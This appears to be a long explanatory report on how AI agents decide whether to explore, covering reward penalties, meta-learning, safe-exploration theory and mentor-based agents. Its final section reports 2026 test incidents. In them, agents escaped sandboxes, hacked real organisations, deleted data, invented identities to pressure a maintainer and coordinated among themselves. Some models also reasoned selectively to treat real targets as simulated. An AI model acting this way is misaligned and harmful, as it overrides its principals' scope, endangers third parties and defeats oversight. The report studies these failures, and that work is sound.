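However, the model mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Given two attempts at the same household task, it was no better at predicting which would succeed, though it did improve at this in the first few steps of another text game. An agent choosing between paths needs to be able to compare attempts at the same task, because it can't work out which approach to drop just from knowing that the whole task is hard.

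### Putting a price on each search

Another approach is to reduce an agent's reward during training when it makes needless probes. In *MASH*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with up to five searches. A correct answer received a smaller reward if the model had searched more than it needed to, and a wrong answer received none.

To judge how many searches a question needed, they had the model answer it several times during training. If the most economical correct attempt used n searches and another correct attempt used m, one version of the reward for the second attempt was

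λ^(m − n)

With λ set to 0.5, each unnecessary search halved the reward. A milder version cut the reward by about 10% for a search on a question the model had also answered from memory, and a strict version removed the whole reward.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions that usually need at most one search, the model trained with the mild penalty still searched once on almost every question and was right 59.8% of the time. With the strict penalty, it answered 36% of questions without searching, and its accuracy was 56.4%. Per 100 questions, the strict penalty saved about 36 searches but lost about 3.4 correct answers, so it is the better choice only if a correct answer is worth less than about ten searches.

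The strictly trained model had learned, to some degree, to recognize which questions it could answer without searching. When the researchers took away its search tool and counted any attempt to search as declining to answer, it declined 85% of the questions the original model always got wrong, but only 19% of those the original model always got right.

This reward compares each of the model's attempts with its own correct attempt that used the fewest searches. If the model searches once in every attempt, the penalty disappears, and the model has no reason to try answering from memory. Gul and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the model on 1,000 examples with a randomly chosen number of searches, so that it began by searching more in some attempts than in others. Without this step, the harsher penalties sometimes made the model search too little. On one set of questions that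 require several facts, the model trained with a harsh penalty stopped searching completely and was right 10% of the time, compared with 46% when it had the initial training.

When the researchers replaced the search tool with a helper that always gave the right answer, every model soon learned to ask for help on every question, even with the initial mixture and the strict penalty.

Penalizing searches doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Search-G1* (2026) found that removing the search penalty from its training reward led to more searches and fewer correct answers. But because the model learns the penalty during training, it may need retraining if searches later become cheaper, whereas Ding and colleagues could change the discount in the prompt.

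### Learning from one attempt to the next

The methods above mostly teach a model to avoid probes that aren't worthwhile. Meta-reinforcement learning can teach it to accept a worse result now to gain information it can use later. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, LaMer trains Qwen3-4B on groups of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt starts from the same initial state with that reflection in its context.

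Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately. LaMer also credits the first attempt for later success. In most experiments, a success on the second attempt counted for 0.6 of a success on the first, and one on the third for 0.36. An early action can therefore earn a reward for what it revealed, even if that attempt failed.

The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site.

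| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three attempts | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer succeeded less often than the ordinary model on the first attempt but more often overall, so the better choice depends on how much a later success is worth. On MineSweeper, LaMer is better if a success on the second attempt is worth more than about 36% of one on the first, assuming the value falls by the same proportion again for the third. The ordinary model is better for a user who can accept only one attempt.

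LaMer also succeeded more often on two kinds of household task it hadn't seen in training, at 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. Keeping only the reflections, without the full record of earlier attempts, improved its results on all three tasks in the table. This fits the earlier evidence that models explore better with a summary than with a long history.

Training with this method took about twice as long, because the second attempt can't begin until the first has finished. The method also requires restarting the task from the same state. A coding agent working on a private copy of a project can do this, but an agent that has already emailed a customer can't.

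### Exploring before the task begins

*Look Before You Leap* also trained models to explore an environment before receiving a task. This method, called explore-then-act, gives the agent a summary of its findings to use during the task. The training used a list of the places, objects and possible actions in each environment, and rewarded the agent for the share it discovered. Exploration alternated with ordinary training, with five task attempts for every exploratory one.

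Training on tasks alone made exploration worse. The average share that Qwen3-4B discovered fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, probably because the reward favoured familiar routes to a solution. With the mixed training, average success across three text environments rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, even when the agent went straight to the task. Adding an exploration phase raised it to 79.5%, but slightly reduced the success of the model trained only on tasks.

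More of the improvement therefore came from the training than from the exploration phase. One reason may be that the agent had learned to try something else when an action failed. In the researchers' analysis of failed runs, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the agent recovered from 20.1% of its errors instead of none.

The agent faced no penalty for exploring. If every task needed its own 100-step exploration phase, the extra 2.3 successes per 100 tasks would take up to 10,000 steps, or about 4,300 per extra success. That would be hard to justify for one task, but the number of exploration steps per task falls if many tasks share an environment and the agent keeps its summary. A ten-step phase did more harm than good.

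### What would long tasks require?

The methods depend on different kinds of information, and the researchers tested all of them on fairly short tasks.

| Method | What it needs | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying priors | known costs and good probabilities | tasks with a few decisions each |
| Pricing searches | a suitable penalty and many questions with known answers | questions with up to five searches |
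| Training across attempts | many similar tasks that can restart | up to three attempts at a game or simulated task |
| Explore-then-act training | many similar environments and a list of what they contain | up to 100 exploratory steps |

None of these experiments showed that an agent can learn to weigh whether to explore on tasks lasting hours. Kaddour and colleagues examined longer runs than most, up to 15 minutes, but they tested the models' estimates and didn't train the models to explore. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments have longer horizons, more possible actions and less reliable observations than their tasks.

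Training directly on long tasks would take a lot of time. LaMer uses eight groups of three successive attempts for each task in a training update. If every attempt took five hours, one task would require 120 hours of agent time and take at least 15 hours to finish, even with all eight groups running at once. It would also be hard to tell from the final result which of several hundred probes had been useful.

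It isn't clear how much the largest models would gain from this training. Without such training, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the listed items in the text environments, compared with 28.5% for Qwen3-4B. Opus 4.5 estimated its own chances of success poorly, which suggests that a leading model may need better estimates more than encouragement to explore.

Supplying priors is probably the easiest method to apply to long tasks, because it doesn't require retraining the agent. The harness could record the agent's probability estimate for each path and the result of the probe, then use those records to correct later estimates. Correcting estimates for unlikely paths would take a lot of data. If 5% of such paths are good, an estimate from 100 records has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 5% reliably from 2%. Using 400 records would halve the error.

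The record would also be incomplete, because the agent sees results only for the paths it probes. If it always skips paths it gives a 2% chance of working, it can't discover that 10% of them would have worked. It would have to test a few of them, choosing probes that are harmless and use few resources, to find out whether its estimates are too low.

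## What happens to the threshold when a probe can do lasting harm?

So far, a failed probe has cost the agent only time. But a trial run on a live system can overwrite data, and a test message can reach a real customer. Suppose the ten-minute sample from the archive example runs on the only copy of the archive and has a probability q of corrupting it. Repairing the archive would take 100,000 minutes (H), or about ten months of full-time work. A perfect probe is now worthwhile only if its expected saving, pG, exceeds c + qH, so the exploration threshold becomes

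p > (c + qH)/G

| Chance that the sample corrupts the archive | Expected harm in minutes | Lowest chance of success that justifies the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 3.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 37% |
| 0.2% | 200 | 70% |
| above 0.29% | above 290 | never |

An agent that gives the method a 10% chance of working should run the sample only if the chance of corruption is below 0.02%. The table is based on the assumption that the danger arises the first time the agent uses the method on the archive, whether in a test or not. If the agent could adopt the method untested without endangering the archive, the sample would never be worth more than 120 minutes, and a 0.11% chance of corruption would rule it out however likely the agent thought the method was to work.

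Often the agent can reduce H instead. Suppose it first spends five minutes copying the archive, and restoring the copy would take 20 minutes. With a 0.1% chance of corruption, the threshold falls from 37% to 5%. If the agent were going to run the sample anyway, the copy would be worth making even if it took an hour and a half.

### A small number that is hard to estimate

The threshold rises more than fivefold when q, the chance that a probe does lasting harm, goes from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and an agent can rarely tell those two apart. After n similar probes without harm, it can be 95% confident only that q is below about 3/n. Showing that q is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless probes, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. No single task provides that many, so the agent has to rely on what it knows about the system, such as whether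 a command can write to the disk.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a cautious upper limit on q for an agent that doesn't know which theory of its environment is true. For each theory i, the agent multiplies the theory's current probability by the chance of harm under that theory. It takes the largest result and divides:

q ≤ max P(i | data) P(harm | i) / (δ P(i*))

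Here i* is the true theory, P(i*) is the probability the agent gave it at the start, and the limit holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent initially gave the truth a 10% chance, so the divisor is 0.005. A theory that predicts harm with certainty then produces a limit of 20%, even after evidence has reduced the theory's probability to 0.1%. For the limit to fall to 0.01%, that probability would have to fall to one in two million. An agent that relied on this limit would turn down many harmless probes.

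### Risks that add up

If each probe carries a 0.1% risk of lasting harm, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 independent probes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of about 0.001% per probe. The same figures apply if 1,000 agents each run one probe, though most of those agents would have no harm in their own records. If a single hidden fault made all the probes dangerous, the chance of any harm would be lower for the same risk per probe, but harms would come in clusters.

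If the harms simply add up, subtracting qH from each probe's value already accounts for them. In the archive example, rounding a 0.1% risk down to zero leaves out 100 minutes of expected harm per probe, ten times the probe's duration.

An agent can also leave out harm because it falls on someone other than its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The principal gets the 300 minutes if the method works, but other people may depend on the archive. Suppose the principal would bear only a tenth of H. At a 0.1% risk, the threshold is 6.7% if the agent counts only the principal's share of the harm and 37% if it counts everyone's. If the method has a 20% chance of working, taking the sample gains the principal 40 minutes on average, but everyone together loses an average of 50 minutes.

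*Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar gap in natural resource development, where the best level of investment for a private investor is higher than the best level for society. An agent that counts only its principal's losses will explore too much for the same reason.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The threshold treats a permanent loss like any other large loss. But when the agent might learn more later, an irreversible action also removes the chance to use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it in the same year. The OECD defines their "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

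Suppose a developer can fill in a wetland now for a profit of 60, or wait a year and make 50. If left alone, the wetland is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90, and a study will reveal which within the year. Filling it in now beats preserving it for good, since 60 is more than the average of 55. Waiting is better than either, with an average of 70, because the developer can leave the wetland alone if the study shows it is worth 90 and fill it in for 50 if it is worth 20.

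Without the study, waiting would be worth only 55, so learning adds 15, which is the quasi-option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use a related measure for business investment. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how the two are connected. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning adds once you have decided to preserve, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net benefit of preserving when you expect to learn. In the wetland example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 70 − 60 = 10.

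A risky probe is unusual because the irreversible act is itself a way of learning. The agent should therefore look for a safer source of the same information, such as the documentation or a test on invented data, before it risks the archive. Waiting also makes sense if a backup will finish overnight, but it doesn't help if the agent will learn nothing in the meantime and the risk will stay the same. Inaction can also be irreversible, for example when a disk is failing or a deadline is about to pass.

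### Why standard guarantees assume recoverable mistakes

Over a longer horizon, the gain from a probe can outweigh a fixed harm. With ten archives to process instead of one, the threshold at a 0.1% risk falls from 37% to 3.7%, because the gain grows while the harm, H, stays the same. But harms that end the agent's work grow with the horizon, because the agent loses more work.

In the earlier example with T rounds, a known option pays 0.5 every time and an unknown option pays 1 every time with probability p. Suppose there is also a probability q that the unknown option is a trap, which leaves the agent with nothing in any round. The threshold for trying it changes from 1/(T + 1) to

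p > (1 + q(T − 1))/(T + 1)

With 99 rounds, a 5% chance of a trap raises the threshold from 1% to 5.9%, and the threshold stays above 5% however long the horizon is. If the known option yields 0.9 per round, a trap takes away nine times as much per round as a good discovery adds, so over a long horizon the chance of a good discovery (p) must be at least nine times the chance of a trap (q).

Most learning theory leaves out traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. Standard bandit problems have none, and for tasks in which actions change the agent's situation, researchers often assume ergodicity (the agent can get from any state to any other) or return the agent to the start after each attempt. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what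 works, which is acceptable only if the agent can recover from any mistake.

An agent can also have low average regret and still face a high risk of catastrophe. If it runs a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 100 rounds out of a million, its average risk is one in a million per round, but its overall chance of catastrophe is 63%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get the chance of avoiding it throughout, and require the agent's total extra risk, not its average, to approach zero.

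Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. Without prior knowledge, outside help or a way to undo its choice, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

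### Staying able to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety through ergodicity, so a safe agent avoids moves that might leave it unable to return. Enforcing this rule exactly is NP-hard, so the paper's algorithm searches only some of the safe plans. This keeps it efficient, but it may miss the best plan. In experiments, including one on Martian terrain, the algorithm explored better than classical methods, which can get stuck early.

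A route back protects an agent only if the agent judges danger correctly. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover beside a crater. One version avoided dangerous ground but didn't check that it could get back, and it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another checked for a route back but ignored the danger of the terrain, so it treated every place as reachable. The full method checked both the terrain and the route back, and it explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

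A coding agent can take an equivalent precaution by working on a copy or saving a version it can restore. Neither undoes changes to shared systems, such as the renamed account in the simulated software company.

### Risk budgets

A constrained Markov decision process allows some risk but limits the total. If r(t) is the reward at step t and k(t) is the harm, the agent solves

maximise E[Σ r(t)] subject to E[Σ k(t)] ≤ d

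where d is the risk budget. Suppose an agent may run a total risk of 0.1% during a task. One type of probe saves 20 minutes on average at a risk of 0.001%, and another saves 100 minutes at a risk of 0.05%. The agent could run about a hundred of the first type and save 2,000 minutes, or two of the second and save 200. It should prefer the type that saves more per unit of risk, even though each probe saves less.

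With a budget, the designer doesn't have to estimate H, but the agent still has to estimate q. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the closest results on unknown safety constraints assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, can observe the safety costs and periodically returns to the start. A working default path may provide the safe policy, but a company's live database doesn't reset periodically. Risk also accumulates across tasks. If 1,000 independent tasks each use a budget of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harm is again 63%.

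### An agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that keeps exploring until it is sure of finding the best behaviour. It studies agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any environment with computable probabilities, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient in one way, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as it does the best it can there.

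Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either cause that event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. The proof's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

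Suppose the agent has tried some risky sequence of actions ten times and never tries it again. A second environment could be identical to the real one except that the eleventh attempt brings perfect reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two. An agent that stops after ten attempts would fail in the second environment, so an agent that must succeed in every environment can't stop. The same argument applies after any finite number of attempts.

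The agent therefore repeats every sequence without limit, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one sequence has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a 0.1% risk, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than 1 in 20,000. A weaker form of optimality, which only requires the agent to do well on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

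The theorem is better read as a warning about a design goal than as a forecast for current agents. It covers unlimited time and every computable environment, while many language-model agents stop exploring after a few attempts. "Incapacitated" can also describe a harmless condition, since a coding agent in a secure sandbox may be unable to destroy itself and still do all its work. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself.

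The theorem does not apply to an agent that uses an exploration threshold, because such an agent is willing to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never starts giving a reward. The agent values reward in each round 10% less than in the one before. The second action is worth trying in the first round because there is a 25% chance that it already gives a reward. After a failure in round 100, the chance that it will ever do so is only about 1%, and another attempt would lower the agent's expected reward. The agent should then give up, although it may miss a permanent doubling of its reward.

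### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and colleagues' alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is safe, but it could still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

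In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that weakness by reversing the hidden-heaven argument. For any event that has never happened, the agent can imagine an environment that matches the real one until the event occurs and then never gives reward again. Past experience can't rule this out either. An agent that takes such possibilities seriously will avoid causing anything unprecedented.

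Their agent ranks its theories of the environment by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a share β of its belief. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result among those theories. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option is worthless in the worst case. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause a given event is at least

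1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c_E is the prior probability of its disastrous twin divided by w. The designers don't need to describe the event or even know about it, although a program must be able to detect it within set limits on time and memory.

This protection can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c_E is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. The agent would then have to consider nearly every theory it had not ruled out, and Cohen and Hutter say their method is tractable only for very simple sets of theories. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but they don't show how long this takes.

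In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

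The safety guarantee covers simple events. If the shortest program that recognises an event is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent's own choices never cause the event before a mentor does. Covering an event whose program is ten bits longer requires an L about a thousand times as large. The proven limit on lost performance grows roughly with the square of L.

The mentor's workload also falls slowly. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth. That schedule makes the proof work, but a practical system might use the mentor less. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs. They also acknowledge that it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful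 ones, so it may be unable to achieve results beyond its mentors' abilities.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid reasoning over all possible environments by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. They first show that this assumption isn't enough. If a range of situations is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long horizon catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even if the mentor would always have avoided it.

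The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent acts only if the mentor took that action in a similar situation before. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions. As the horizon grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

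Avoiding catastrophe would be easy for an agent that did nothing useful. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to earning rewards when actions can have permanent effects. Both the number of questions and the reward lost compared with the mentor grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The next table shows what this means over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

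| Dimensions | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 3% only after about 10^33 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. A language model starts with far more knowledge. But the guarantee also requires the agent to measure exactly how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar situations is still an open problem, so an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy won't detect that it should ask.

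All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor would run the sample on the only copy of the archive, an agent that matches the mentor's safety may do so too. Even a careful mentor can struggle if it takes over partway through a task, because it inherits the effects of what the agent has already done.

When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, lets a learner abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The learner's regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is most meaningful when there are few. A cruder option for language-model agents is to quit the task. On ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tool use, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that explicitly allowing agents to quit made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. But quitting abandons the whole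 task, even when a clarifying question might have been enough to finish it safely.

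## What have agents done when exploration took them beyond their instructions?

An agent can weigh the harm of a probe only if it recognises that the probe might hurt someone. In 2026, AI developers and a government institute reported cases in which agents missed or disregarded that danger. The agents had gone outside their scope, meaning the systems, data and actions their principals had authorised for the task. An unsanctioned exploratory action is a probe or attempt that an agent makes outside that scope to further its assigned task.

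The most serious cases come from cybersecurity tests. In a common type, called capture the flag, the tester hides secret text (the flag) on a target computer, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Testers also switch off the filters that block hacking in public products, to measure what the model can do.

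### The incidents

In July, agents in an OpenAI test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity while trying to pass ExploitGym, a difficult hacking benchmark. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

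OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. Those who joined recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought the results would help the other agents. These counts are approximate because the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, focused on one week in July and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts.

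OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

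| Model | What it did | How the run or attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | the session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records | the company's system stopped responding |
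| Internal research model | lost contact with its target, searched nearby systems and broke into one that belonged to somebody else | the model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | accidentally made its own target unreachable, then broke into an outside organisation's machine | the model used up its token budget |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI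 has found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and open internet access. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But AISI says misconfigured tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but it didn't monitor the runs in real time and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

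Axios notes that Meta has also reported models hacking real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that models told they had no internet access could reasonably mistake real systems for simulated ones, because hacking tests often closely imitate real systems.

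By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It acknowledged relying too much on the models' written reasoning to judge what they believed, and it identified two problems with their behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Either problem makes an agent explore when it shouldn't. In the threshold calculation, biased reasoning makes the agent underestimate the probability of harm, and recklessness makes it give the harm too little weight.

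The best evidence of bias comes from a test in which Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged the system to be real for only about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

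Even if a good simulation looks real, realistic results should have left the probability of a simulation roughly where it was. Mythos 5 instead treated realism as a sign of an unusually elaborate simulation. When Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked about real-world effects, the share of answers that acknowledged them peaked at about 88% soon after the model chose its plan. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

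Even weak evidence that the target was real should have added up. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 5% chance to its target being real, then sees ten independent results, each 1.5 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 75%.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its reasoning was unsound. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text showed signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation. Anthropic regards the tools' output as weak evidence because they can invent explanations.

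### What a 5% chance would justify

Anthropic also replayed the run up to action 81, just after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, and asked the model for the probability that the target was someone else's real infrastructure. The model answered 5%. Anthropic then pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model called its first answer a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

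We can compare both answers with the threshold. Let r be the probability that the target is real, G the gain from capturing the flag and H the harm to a real target. If success counts only when the target is simulated, and the plan would certainly work there, its expected value is (1 − r)G − rH. Proceeding is worthwhile only if

H/G < (1 − r)/r

At 5%, the harm must be less than 19 times the gain. The limit is lower if the plan may fail even in a simulation, as the next table shows.

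| Chance that the target is real | Largest acceptable harm if the plan is certain to work | Largest acceptable harm if the plan has a 10% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain | 9.9 times the gain |
| 2% | 49 times the gain | 4.9 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain | 1.9 times the gain |
| 25% | 3 times the gain | 0.3 times the gain |
| 50% | equal to the gain | 0.1 times the gain |

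The gain was one flag in one run of a test, while the possible harm included running malicious code on strangers' computers. The harm could hardly be less than 19 times the gain. Even at 1%, the case for proceeding looks poor, because the plan relied on several uncertain steps.

The model lowered its estimate from 5% to between 1% and 2% without seeing any new evidence about the target, which made a harm 49 to 99 times as large as the gain acceptable. More thought can correct a careless estimate, but it shouldn't predictably favour the plan the agent has already chosen. In the replays where Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it switched to saying it was certain the environment was simulated, and 7% of the time it stopped or limited its actions. Some of that switching may be regression to the mean, because Anthropic asked this only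 of copies that had just given a relatively high estimate.

The model also argued, more convincingly, that it was only registering an account, which was not yet the harmful act, and said it would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. An agent can sensibly take a harmless first step if it will reconsider before the dangerous one. In the original run, however, when the model found that it needed a phone number to register an email address, it looked for ways to get one.

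The threshold calculation also gives the value of testing the model's assumption. If the harm is ten times the gain G from the flag and the chance of a real target is 5%, proceeding at once is worth 0.95G − 0.5G = 0.45G. An agent that first found out for certain whether the target was real could avoid all the harm and expect 0.95G. The check is therefore worth 0.5G, or half as much as the flag, and the agent should have been willing to spend a long time on it. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of actions looking for ways to open an account, but it never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, which was the most important question.

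### Evidence that the target is real

If Mythos 5 had been weighing harm against gain, stronger evidence that the target was real should have made it more likely to stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript at two early points and letting the model continue for five turns. When Anthropic added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that the target looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

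The model may still have considered the risk. "Might be real" could mean a 10% chance, and an agent would still go ahead at those odds if it judged the harm to be less than nine times the gain. But if the model thought the chance was one half, going ahead would make sense only if it judged the harm of attacking a real system to be smaller than the benefit of capturing a flag.

Anthropic saw a much larger effect when it added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. No replay continued with the original plan, and in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. Mythos 5 would therefore avoid a target it treated as real, but it seems to have needed near certainty before the risk affected what it did. A threshold based on expected harm would have stopped it much earlier.

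The internal research model did test its assumption. After its target went down, it spent about 50,000 tokens on experiments and reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real internet, while a separate copy later put the share at 66% for the same evidence. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

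Good's theorem assumes that an agent updates correctly, which this model did not do. Its tests took little effort and could have prevented the attack, but its biased interpretation of the results removed most of their value. When Anthropic replaced the mixed evidence with unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model never attacked the targets it had found and always began to search for others that might be simulated.

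### Reminders of scope and permission

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real. In replays, it did so 89% of the time but still claimed to be authorised 75% of the time, usually because it could reach the company's website from the test network and the name matched. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no such permission.

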